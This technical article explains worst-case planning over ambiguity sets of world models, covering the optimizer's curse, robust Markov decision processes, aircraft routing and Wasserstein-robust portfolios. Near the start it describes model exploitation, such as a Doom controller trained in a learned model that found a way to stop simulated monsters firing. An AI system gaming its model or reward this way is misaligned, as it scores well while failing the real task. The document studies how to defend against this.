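# Worst-case planning over sets of world models as a defense against exploiting model error

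## How a planner finds the errors in its world model

Worst-case planning over sets of world models is a family of methods for choosing actions when no single model of the world is reliable enough to act on. A world model describes what follows from each action in each situation, and can be written by hand or learned from data. A planner is any procedure that searches for the actions a world model rates best. Engineers use the two together because trying out actions in a model is usually cheaper and safer than trying them in the world. However, the search tends to settle on actions whose results the model overrates. Worst-case planning therefore uses a set of plausible models and rates each action by the lowest score it gets from any of them.

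Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, encountered this weakness when they trained an agent to play a scene from the shooting game Doom, in which the player only has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained neural networks on the recordings to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside this learned model of the game. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to a maximum of 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

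In early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters in the model from firing at all during some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. The real game has no such mechanism. Ha and Schmidhuber pointed out that the controller could read the model's internal state directly, not just what a player sees on the screen, which made such tricks easy to find.

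They published no separate score for that trick, but they did publish scores for controllers trained at different settings of a "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the model's predictions. At the lowest setting, 0.1, the controller survived 2,086 steps on average in the model and 193 in the real game. Random play survives 210 steps in the real game, and the gap between 193 and 210 is well within the spread of the scores. At this setting the monsters in the model failed to fire whatever the controller did, so the result reflects a gross error in the model more than a clever exploit of a small one. The controller had learned nothing about dodging. At 0.5 the scores were 2,060 in the model and 196 in the real game.

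Raising the temperature, which adds noise to the model, helped up to a point. In the conference version of the work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the final agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 and scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in the game. At 1.30 the scores fell to 732 and 753, because a very noisy model is too hard to learn much in. Adding noise resembles worst-case planning but is cruder, because it makes the model harsher everywhere, whether or not the model is likely to be wrong there.

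The problem persists in world models newer than the small networks of 2018. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners on three publicly released world models that predict the future from images. One task was to move through a door between two rooms. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 that the model rated best, sampled again around those, and repeated this 30 times. Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every round. The share of problems solved peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the model's predicted cost kept falling. They traced the bad plans on this task to position labels in the training data that did not match the images.

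In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, longer search failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8% or less. These failures are hard to detect during planning because the predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones about as well as chance.

### The optimizer's curse

A search tends to find actions that the model overrates, even when the model underrates actions just as often. Part of the reason is statistical and does not depend on neural networks. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, the estimate of the chosen option is too high on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its error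 happens to be positive.

Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option is not underestimated on average. The chosen option, C, has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, B, and B's true value is at least as high as C's. C's overestimate (its estimate minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as B's. B is the same option whatever the estimates turn out to be, so its overestimate averages zero, and C's must average zero or more.

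The size of the effect grows with the number of options. Take options whose true values are all equal, with independent errors that follow a normal distribution. With three options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with ten it is 1.54. This is close to the worst case. Errors that move together across the options reduce the disappointment, and so does a wide separation between their true values. (Smith and Winkler's original figures for the effect of separation contained a simulation error, but the pattern survived in Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.)

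Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse inflates the estimate for the chosen option but doesn't necessarily make the choice wrong. If every option is equally uncertain and nothing else distinguishes them, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet, even though it will probably turn out worse than estimated. The choice itself goes wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others, since the noisy ones supply most of the extreme values. A planner with a learned world model is nearly always in this position, because the model is accurate about situations that resemble its training data and unreliable elsewhere, and nothing in an ordinary search keeps the planner near that data.

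Errors in a world model compound when a planner simulates many steps, because each wrong prediction becomes the starting point for the next. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, from a fixed record of past behavior. It uses the term "model exploitation" for optimization that leads a policy to states and actions where the model wrongly predicts high reward. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) similarly describes how a planner's actions push the model into regions that were rare or absent in its training data, and how even small errors accumulate over the simulation.

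A more accurate model helps less than one might hope. Levine and colleagues reproduce a bound on the gap between a policy's value in the model and its value in reality, in which the model's error per step is multiplied by roughly the square of the planning horizon. With an error of 1% per step and a horizon of about 100 steps, the bound is 198 times the largest reward available in one step. No policy could earn more than 100 times that reward over the horizon, so the bound provides no guarantee. The actual gap can be smaller, but a planner tends to find the cases where it is large because it searches for the plan with the highest predicted value.

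### Twenty poorly modeled actions

A small example shows how a set of models can help. A planner has one well-understood action, truly worth 1.2, which every model rates correctly, and twenty poorly modeled actions, each truly worth 0. Each model's estimate of each poorly modeled action has an independent error drawn from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

A planner with one such model picks a worthless action whenever at least one of the twenty estimates exceeds 1.2. Each estimate stays below 1.2 with probability 0.885, so all twenty do with probability 0.885 to the twentieth power, or 0.087. The planner therefore picks a worthless action about 91% of the time. On average it forecasts a reward of about 1.9 and receives about 0.1.

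Suppose the planner instead has five models with independent errors and rates each action by the lowest of the five estimates. A worthless action then looks better than the safe one only if all five models overrate it by more than 1.2. The probability of that is 0.115 to the fifth power, about 2 in 100,000, so with twenty such actions the planner picks a worthless one about 0.04% of the time. If the five models all make the same errors, their estimates are identical and the failure rate is 91% again.

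Intermediate cases are probably more realistic, since models trained on the same data with similar methods are likely to share some mistakes, although whether real ensembles make independent errors is an empirical question. If half of the error variance is common to all five models, the failure rate is about 15%, several hundred times the rate for independent errors.

Caution also has a downside. Suppose that one poorly modeled action is actually worth 2, more than the safe one. The last column of the table gives the chance that this action's rating is above 1.2.

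| How the planner rates an action | Picks a worthless action | Rates an action worth 2 above the safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 91% | 79% |
| Average of five models, independent errors | 7% | 96% |
| Lowest of five models, independent errors | 0.04% | 30% |
| Lowest of five models, half the error variance shared | 15% | 49% |
| Lowest of five models, identical errors | 91% | 79% |

In the second row, averaging the five models looks better than taking the lowest estimate if a worthless action only wastes an opportunity. It looks much worse if some of the poorly modeled actions would destroy the robot. The argument for taking the lowest estimate depends on mistakes being harmful enough that the 7% outweighs the opportunities that averaging keeps.

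Smith and Winkler's remedy is an alternative to worst-case planning. They start with a prior, the decision maker's probability distribution over the true values before seeing the estimates, and pull each estimate toward it, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. With the right prior, this eliminates the disappointment. Ben-Haim objects that it is often unclear where the distributions would come from. Worst-case methods appeal mainly to people who take that objection seriously.

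### Sets of models and the maximin rule

A planner's ambiguity set, which many papers call an uncertainty set, is the set of candidate world models over which it takes the worst case. The maximin rule chooses the policy with the highest value under its worst model in the set. The set can be a short list, like the five models above, or it can contain every model within some distance, the radius, of a best estimate. In Ben-Haim's simplest version, each option has its own error scale, and its worst-case value is its estimate minus the radius times that scale. For the twenty actions, with a single model and an error scale of 1, a radius of 1 lowers the failure rate to 24% and the chance of accepting the action worth 2 to 42%. A radius of 2 lowers the failure rate to 1.4% and the chance of accepting that action to 12%.

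A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that a decision maker uses when the evidence does not single out one distribution. Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member, and closed means that the set includes its boundary.

If the true world is in the ambiguity set, no policy's worst-case value can exceed its true value. The policy chosen by the maximin rule therefore does at least as well, on average, as its worst-case value, which is at least as high as that of the truly best policy. So the loss from caution is at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its worst-case value. A small set that contains the true world keeps this loss small, but a large one may not.

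That argument holds only if the true world is in the ambiguity set. A system's hypothesis class consists of all the world models it can consider, and realizability is the assumption that this class contains the true world. Without realizability, an ambiguity set drawn from the class can still be useful, but the guarantee does not apply.

The example suggests four questions to put to any method of this kind.

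1. What is in the set? Five models with separate errors and five copies of one model are both sets of five, and the failure rates were 0.04% and 91%.

2. Does the set contain the truth where the planner goes? It need not do so everywhere. With a radius of 2, the true values of all twenty actions lie within the set only about 39% of the time, yet the planner goes wrong 1.4% of the time, because only a large overestimate can lure it away from the safe action.

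3. Can the planner compute the minimum? The example requires one hundred numbers. A policy that picks one of 21 actions in each of ten situations is already one of about 17 trillion policies, and if the set is infinite then finding its worst member is a search in its own right. If that search stops short of the worst model, the ratings are too high again.

4. What does the planner give up? An action worth 2 lost to an action worth 1.2 in 70% of cases with five independent models, and adding models to the set makes this worse.

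The first and last of these are in tension. Levine and colleagues observe that, in practice, imperfect uncertainty sets produce either overly conservative estimates, which impede learning, or overly loose ones, which the policy exploits. They add that the sets must meet a higher standard here than in exploration, where a learner seeks out uncertain actions. An exploring learner only needs its set to include some good behavior, while a cautious one needs the set to show how far it can rely on each estimate.

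*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both distinguish errors in the objective from the exploitation of a faulty environment or model. Worst-case planning does not correct an error in the objective if every model in the set uses the same mistaken reward or faulty safety specification.

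## Robust Markov decision processes: planning against the worst transition probabilities

Robust Markov decision processes apply the maximin rule to a sequence of decisions in which each action changes the situation for the next. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such problems. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the ordinary version by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probabilities of the starting state, transition probabilities, and rewards. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the planner takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that move. Together, the transition probabilities and rewards form a world model. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the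 planner got there.

Rewards count for less the later they arrive. A reward $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its amount, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The planner finds the best policy by solving the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the highest value the planner can get starting from state $s$. For each action, the sum averages the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state over the possible next states. The planner then takes the action with the largest sum. It can solve the equation by starting from any guess for $V$, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$.

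In the robust version the planner has an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition tables instead of a single table, and it looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Bigr]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}$ is the average over everything that can happen when the planner follows $\pi$ and the true table is $P$. Researchers often speak of an adversary who sees the policy and picks the worst table. The adversary is only a way of describing the minimum.

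Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, which became a journal article in 2005, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that under a condition known as rectangularity this problem has a Bellman equation of its own:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

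The only new element is the minimum over $p$ in $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, the set of distributions over next states that the planner considers possible after action $a$ in state $s$. Repeatedly updating a guess solves this equation too.

### A maintenance problem worked by hand

At the start of each month, a machine in a workshop is good, worn or broken. A good machine earns 28 during the month and is worn by the next. The owner of a worn machine can overhaul it for 10, which always makes it good, or patch it for 1, which makes it good with probability $p$ and otherwise breaks it. Replacing a broken machine costs 90 and gives a good one the following month. The discount factor is 0.9. Of the 20 patches on record, 19 worked, so the best estimate of $p$ is 0.95, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 0.75 to almost 1.

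Write $G$, $W$ and $B$ for the values of a good, worn and broken machine. If the owner always overhauls, then

$$G = 28 + 0.9W, \qquad W = -10 + 0.9G, \qquad B = -90 + 0.9G$$

and the solution is $G = 100$, $W = 80$, $B = 0$. With these values, patching a worn machine is worth $-1 + 0.9\,(100p + 0\,(1-p))$, or $90p - 1$.

An ordinary planner sets $p$ to 0.95 and gets 84.5, which is more than 80, so it switches to patching. Solving the equations again for an owner who always patches gives $G = 120.9$, $W = 103.2$ and $B = 18.8$. Overhauling a worn machine would now be worth 98.8, less than the 103.2 from patching it, so the ordinary planner always patches.

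The robust planner assumes the worst $p$ in the interval. A good machine is worth more than a broken one, so the worst $p$ is the lowest, 0.75. At that $p$, patching is worth 66.5, less than the 80 from overhauling, so the robust plan is to overhaul. Patching is worth $90p - 1$, which equals 80 at $p = 0.9$, so the robust plan differs from the plan based on the estimate whenever the estimate is above 0.9 and the bottom of the interval is below 0.9.

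| True chance that a patch holds | Value of a good machine, always patching | Value of a good machine, always overhauling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120.9 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 42.2 | 100 |

The robust plan gives up 20.9 if the estimate is right and saves 57.8 if the truth is at the bottom of the interval. The maximin rule uses only the bottom of the interval, however likely either case is, so the choice of confidence level, or more generally of the radius, is an important statistical question.

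### Routing an aircraft around a storm

*Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, by Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, applies the method to a simulated flight of 360 nautical miles at 480 miles an hour, with a possible storm across the direct route. Weather updates arrive every 15 minutes, and the pilot knows for certain only the weather within 15 minutes' flight. After each update, the planner chooses where to head next. A storm has an 80% chance of lasting until the next update, and a clear sky has a 25% chance of turning into a storm.

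The traditional approach is to treat a predicted storm as a certain obstacle and fly around it, which lengthened the trip by 51.5%. An ordinary planner with exactly the right probabilities would have a delay of only 8.02%. But forecasters cannot determine the probabilities that precisely, and Nilim and colleagues estimate the ordinary planner's delay at 25.1% or more when the probabilities are wrong.

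The robust planner used an ambiguity set computed from counts of past weather changes, 100 starting from a storm and 100 starting from clear sky. When the probabilities contained errors, its delay was almost 10% lower than the ordinary planner's. It took 8.32 seconds to compute a route, while the ordinary planner took 3.83 seconds.

These numbers come from one simplified scenario with a single storm, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to real traffic. The comparison is still useful because the traditional approach is also a kind of worst-case planning, with a set so large that it always plans for the storm, and it did much worse than either planner. The robust planner's advantage came from a set small enough that it could still choose the direct route when the storm was likely to clear.

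### Why rectangularity makes the problem solvable

An ambiguity set is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state-action pair independently of its choices for other pairs. The robust Bellman equation relies on this because it has a separate minimum for each pair.

The separate minimums are easy to compute because, once the planner has values for the next states, each minimum is taken over a weighted sum of those values, with the unknown probabilities as weights. In the maintenance problem this meant checking one end of an interval. Nilim and El Ghaoui use sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and reduce each minimum to a search over a single number. This multiplies the computation by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. They also prove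 that, with discounting and an infinite horizon, it makes no difference whether the adversary picks one table permanently or a new one at every step.

Without rectangularity, one unknown can govern several steps. If two steps in a row each succeed with the same unknown probability $p$, the probability of succeeding at both is $p^2$, and over many steps a policy's value becomes a function of the unknowns with many local minima. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, cite earlier proofs that even computing the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard without rectangularity. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

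The best policy may also need memory, since past outcomes carry information about the unknown transition probabilities. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, one fixed action per state is enough, but the planner does not learn as it goes. Even if a hundred patches in a row hold, the owner's plan will not change until someone recomputes the interval.

### Hedging against many misfortunes at once

Suppose a courier crosses a bay and comes back, earning 100 for each punctual crossing. A steady wind of unknown direction makes the outward trip punctual with probability $q$ and the return trip with probability $1-q$, where $q$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected pay is 100 whatever $q$ is. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose the two probabilities separately, so it can make both 0.3, which lowers the worst-case expected pay to 60. A robust planner would therefore choose a job that pays a certain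 80 instead, even though the courier job has higher expected pay for every possible $q$.

The same thing happens when the unknowns are unrelated. Suppose there are ten workshops like the one above, each with an interval for $p$ estimated from its own records. The chance that a given workshop's true probability lies below its interval is about 2.5%, and the chance that all ten do is about 1 in 10 quadrillion. The rectangular planner still prepares for all ten being at the bottom of their intervals. That would be sensible if all the patches came from one supplier with a possible manufacturing fault, because it would then be quite plausible for all ten probabilities to be low.

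Researchers have proposed several sets that restrict the adversary more. The least restrictive is the s-rectangular set, where the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can be linked. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start.

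If the adversary could choose $p$ separately for the two actions, it would make both fail, and the planner would earn nothing. Since $p$ must be the same for both, a planner who flips a coin reaches the good state half of the time whatever $p$ is, and earns about 2.4 at a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that always picks the same action still earns nothing in the worst case. So with s-rectangular sets the best policy may have to be random. Randomizing helps only if the adversary knows the odds of the coin but not how it lands.

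Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, introduced r-rectangular sets, which link the transition probabilities of different states. They assume that each row of the transition table is a weighted average of a few distributions, called factors. The weights are fixed and the adversary chooses the factors. In two numerical examples, their policy had a better worst case than the policy from an s-rectangular set, and it also did better when the estimated probabilities were correct.

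However, Grand-Clément and colleagues later proved that this kind of link does not affect any policy's worst-case value when rewards do not depend on the next state. The value stays the same if the r-rectangular set is replaced by the smallest rectangular set that contains it. With a single factor, the adversary does best in every state by putting as much of the factor's weight as possible on the next states with the lowest value, so it would make the same choice even if it could choose separately for each state. The improvement in the 2018 examples must therefore come from comparing sets of different shape or size. Grand-Clément and colleagues also proved that, without restrictions on the rewards, s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets are the only ones for which a Bellman-type equation always gives a policy's worst-case value.

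Other sets, called "lightning does not strike twice" sets, cap the number of states in which the true probabilities may differ from the estimates. With ten workshops and a cap of two, patching everywhere gains 20.9 in each of at least eight workshops and loses 57.8 in each of at most two, compared with overhauling everywhere. In the worst case, it is still about 51 better overall. With a cap of three, it is about 27 worse. Someone has to choose the cap, and the data often don't settle how many such errors are plausible at once. The k-rectangular sets are more general. They let the adversary's options in one state depend on its choices in others, within limits that keep the calculation manageable. A planner that uses them generally needs to keep track of the past.

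### Choosing among policies that tie

The maximin rule ranks policies only by their worst-case value, so it can't distinguish between policies with the same worst-case value. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, where only the second gives a reward. From the first state, one action leads to the second with probability $\xi$ and the other with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is anywhere from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is zero, so the planner never leaves the first state and every policy has a value of zero. For any other $\xi$, the second action is better. At $\xi = 0.25$ and a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing the second action has a value of 4.5, compared with 2.9 for always choosing the first.

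Abate and colleagues call a policy best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and strictly better under at least one. They prove that for every s-rectangular set, some policy is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case. Their algorithm first finds the policies with the best worst-case value. If several tie, it keeps those that do best under the most favorable model. If ties remain, it compares how quickly each policy's value changes as the model moves away from the two extremes.

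The best-effort method was tested on a robot that moves across a slippery grid. In each direction the robot had two actions. One had a fixed chance of slipping, and the other had a chance that lay in an interval with that same number at the top, so the interval action was never worse. PRISM, a widely used program for analyzing Markov decision processes, mostly chose whichever action came first in the input file. When the interval action was listed second, PRISM chose it in only 21% to 23% of states, while the best-effort method chose it in all of them. The extra computation raised the time from 2.0 to 3.9 seconds with 100 states and from 48.9 to 54.4 seconds with 10,000.

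This improvement takes little extra computation, and I see no reason not to use it with a rectangular set, but it only helps with exact ties. It still rejects a policy whose worst case is slightly lower but whose results are far better everywhere else. Abate and colleagues leave near-ties to future work.

### What the calculation costs

Every method above repeats the robust Bellman calculation many times, so the size of problem a planner can handle depends largely on how much computation each round takes. For an ordinary Markov decision process with $S$ states and $A$ actions, one round takes about $AS^2$ operations. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives the following figures for s-rectangular sets, leaving out constants and factors that depend on the desired accuracy. The last column is calculated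 from these figures for 1,000 states and 10 actions.

| How the set measures distance from the estimate | Operations per round | Multiple of the ordinary cost |
|---|---|---|
| No set (ordinary planner) | $AS^2$ | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | $AS^2 \log A$ | about 3 |
| Sum of absolute differences | $AS^2 \log S$ | about 10 |
| Sum of squared differences | $AS^3$ | 1,000 |
| Any of these, with a general-purpose solver | $A^3S^3$ | 100,000 |

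The previous best method for absolute differences took about $AS^3 \log S$ operations, or a thousand times more in this example.

Other work from 2026 concerns "strongly polynomial" algorithms, in which the number of operations is bounded by a polynomial in the number of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs*, found one for (s,a)-rectangular sets that limit the largest single difference in probability, if the discount factor is fixed. Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, extended the result to sets that limit the sum of absolute differences. A fully general version is probably far off, because it would settle a long-standing open problem in linear programming, as *Linear Programming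 Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows.

All of these algorithms need a complete list of states, which can be very long. In the aircraft problem, the number of weather states doubles with each additional storm, and Nilim and colleagues consider about ten storms manageable.

### Where the set comes from

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who have proposed a different kind of pessimistic agent, object that robust planners usually build their sets around measured transition probabilities. Measuring what happens in and around a failure state requires visiting the states that the planner is supposed to avoid.

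The objection applies to the papers above. Nilim and El Ghaoui assume a controlled experiment that starts from each state and counts the transitions that follow. Ho and colleagues assume that the set comes from historical data. The workshop owner has an interval for $p$ only because someone patched 20 machines and broke one. Breaking a machine to get this data is acceptable when a replacement costs 90, but it would not be if the machine were a nuclear reactor.

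The objection is weaker when the dangerous events happen regardless of what the planner does, or when failures are survivable and other people have already recorded them. Meteorologists, for example, can count storms without flying an aircraft into one.

A planner without data can instead use a set that contains every possible distribution. If nobody had ever patched a machine, $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1, patching would be worth −1 in the worst case, and the owner would overhaul. This is safe, but only because overhauling is well understood. The owner would also never learn that patches usually hold, because overhauling produces no data on them. If every action is untested, every policy may have an equally bad worst case, and the maximin rule then can't rank them.

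The choice of distance matters when a failure is possible but absent from the record. Suppose that all 20 patches had held, so that the estimated chance of failure is zero. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the estimate to a candidate distribution is infinite if the candidate gives any probability to an event whose estimated probability is zero. A set based on this divergence therefore contains only the estimate, whatever the radius, and the robust planner patches as if failure were impossible.

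Reversing the order of the two distributions gives a different set, which Nilim and El Ghaoui derive from the likelihood of the data. At the usual 95% level, this set includes failure probabilities up to about 9%, just under the 10% at which overhauling becomes better. Neither set protects against a failure missing from the list of states, because no distribution in either set gives it any probability.

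## Portfolio choice from limited data: how large the ambiguity set should be

The workshop owner took the radius of the ambiguity set from a standard confidence interval for one unknown probability. Choosing a radius is harder when the unknown is a distribution over many quantities. Researchers have studied this problem mostly for one-off decisions, in a field called distributionally robust optimization. The field applies the maximin rule with expected costs in place of values, so the worst distribution is the one with the highest expected cost. It goes back to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who must order stock before knowing the demand.

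*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) tests its method on an investor who divides money among several assets based on a limited number of past returns. The world model is a probability distribution over next year's returns. The obvious estimate is the empirical distribution, which gives each of the $N$ observations a probability of $1/N$. An investor who picks the portfolio that did best on those observations is subject to the optimizer's curse.

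### A ball around the observed data

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn build their ambiguity set from the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability around. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare it to reshaping a pile of dirt, where the cost of each load is its size times the distance it travels. Formally,

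$$W(Q_1,Q_2)=\min_{\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\Pi}\bigl[\|\xi_1-\xi_2\|\bigr]$$

where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are outcomes distributed according to $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, $\|\xi_1-\xi_2\|$ is the distance between them, and $\Pi$ is a plan that specifies how much probability goes from each outcome to each other outcome.

Suppose an investor has 20 yearly returns for one asset, and the worst is a loss of 10%. That loss has a probability of 5% in the empirical distribution, so moving it to a loss of 30% shifts the distribution by a distance of 0.05 × 20, or 1 percentage point. Moving a probability of about 1.1% from a loss of 10% to a loss of 100% shifts it by the same distance. A ball with a radius of 1 point around the empirical distribution therefore contains both altered distributions.

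The investor then solves

$$\hat J=\min_{x}\ \max_{Q\,:\,W(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}^{Q}\bigl[h(x,\xi)\bigr]$$

where $x$ is the portfolio, $\xi$ is the vector of returns, $h$ is the cost, $\hat P_N$ is the empirical distribution and $\varepsilon$ is the radius. The minimum $\hat J$ is called the certificate, because the investor would like to use it as an upper limit on the true expected cost.

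No distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball around the same 20 returns assigns any probability to a total loss, just as none in the ball around the 20 successful patches assigned any to a failure. Kuhn and colleagues call disasters like these, which are possible but have not yet happened, "black swans". Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn add that if the true distribution is continuous, it lies outside the ball at any radius, because every distribution in the ball puts a positive probability on each exact value in the record.

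The chi-square divergence, in its usual form, has the same limitation. Total variation allows outcomes that are not in the record, but it measures only how much probability moves. Moving 1% of the probability to a loss of 11% adds as much distance as moving it to a loss of 100%, so the worst case always moves probability to the most extreme outcome that the investor allows. The Wasserstein distance is larger when probability moves to outcomes further from the record.

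Even with that penalty on moving probability, the worst-case expected loss is infinite for any positive radius if the loss grows with the square of the outcome and outcomes are unbounded. Moving a probability of $\varepsilon/\rho$ over a distance $\rho$ uses up exactly the allowed $\varepsilon$ but adds $\varepsilon\rho$ to the expected loss, which grows without limit as $\rho$ increases. The decision maker then has to bound the outcomes or choose a different distance between distributions.

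### The radius that covers the truth

To get a guarantee, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn choose the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\beta$. When it does, the true expected cost of the chosen portfolio is at most $\hat J$. The guarantee holds for any finite number of observations. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that the probability of extreme outcomes falls exponentially fast with their size. The second assumption is doubtful for stock returns over short periods.

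With $d$ unknown quantities, where $d$ is more than 2, and enough data, the radius is

$$\varepsilon_N(\beta)=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/d}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $d$ and on how quickly extreme outcomes become rare. Halving the radius takes 8 times as much data in three dimensions and 1,024 times as much in ten. An investor with ten assets who goes from 30 observations to 3,000 reduces the radius by only 37%.

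A better proof would not remove this dependence on dimension. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result that no distribution concentrated on $N$ points can approach a general continuous distribution faster than $N^{-1/d}$. This is because halving the spacing between points in every direction of a ten-dimensional space takes $2^{10}$ times as many points.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn nevertheless call this radius over-conservative and advise against using it in practice. The known values of $c_1$ and $c_2$ make the ball larger than necessary, so it misses the true distribution much less often than $\beta$. The formula also depends on the amount of data but not on the data themselves, even though some samples are more informative than others. And the certificate can be a valid upper limit even when the true distribution is outside the ball. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend choosing the radius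 by cross-validation or bootstrapping, which test candidate radii on data that the optimization did not use.

### How the radius changes the portfolio

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulated a market with ten assets. Each asset's return is the sum of a random factor shared by all ten and a random factor of its own. Average yearly returns rise from 3% for the first asset to 30% for the tenth, and risk rises too. The investor minimizes the expected loss plus ten times the conditional value-at-risk, which here is the average loss in the worst 20% of cases. They drew 200 datasets at each of three sizes (30, 300 and 3,000 observations) and computed the best portfolio for a range of radii.

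The effect of the radius is easy to calculate in this problem. If the cost is a convex function of the returns and the returns are unrestricted, the worst-case expected cost is the average cost on the record plus the radius times the steepest slope of the cost. Distance in the experiment is the sum of the absolute changes in the ten returns, so the worst case puts the whole change on the asset with the largest weight. With these settings, the steepest slope is $1+10/0.2=51$ times that weight. The investor therefore minimizes

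$$\text{cost on the record}\;+\;51\,\varepsilon\cdot(\text{largest weight})$$

The penalty is $51\varepsilon$ with everything in one asset and $5.1\varepsilon$ with equal weights, which is the lowest possible because the largest of ten weights cannot be below 10%. As the radius grows, the penalty outweighs the record and the portfolio moves toward equal weights, as it did in the simulations.

The move toward equal weights depends on the distance measure. If distance were the largest change in any single return, the worst case could lower all ten returns at once. The penalty would then be $51\varepsilon$ for every portfolio, so the radius would not affect the choice. The same happens in the newsvendor problem if an unsold paper costs 1 and a missed sale costs 4, because the steepest slope is 4 for every order and the penalty raises the certificate by the same amount. In such problems the robust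 method makes the forecast less optimistic without changing the decision.

At all three sample sizes, the portfolio's true cost fell as the radius increased from zero to a critical value, then rose. So a moderate amount of worst-case planning helped, but too much discarded useful information about which assets were better. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also measured reliability, the share of the 200 datasets in which the certificate was at least as high as the true cost. Reliability rose steeply toward 100% near the critical radius. They saw this in all their simulations but could not explain it theoretically.

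The investor cannot observe the true cost, so has to estimate the best radius. In the holdout method, the investor computes a portfolio for each candidate radius from 80% of the data and keeps the radius whose portfolio does best on the other 20%. Five-fold cross-validation repeats this five times, holding out a different fifth each time, and averages the resulting radii. Cross-validation performed slightly better than the holdout method and was considerably more reliable, but took five times the computation. With either method, the robust portfolios tended to do better than those that relied on the empirical distribution alone.

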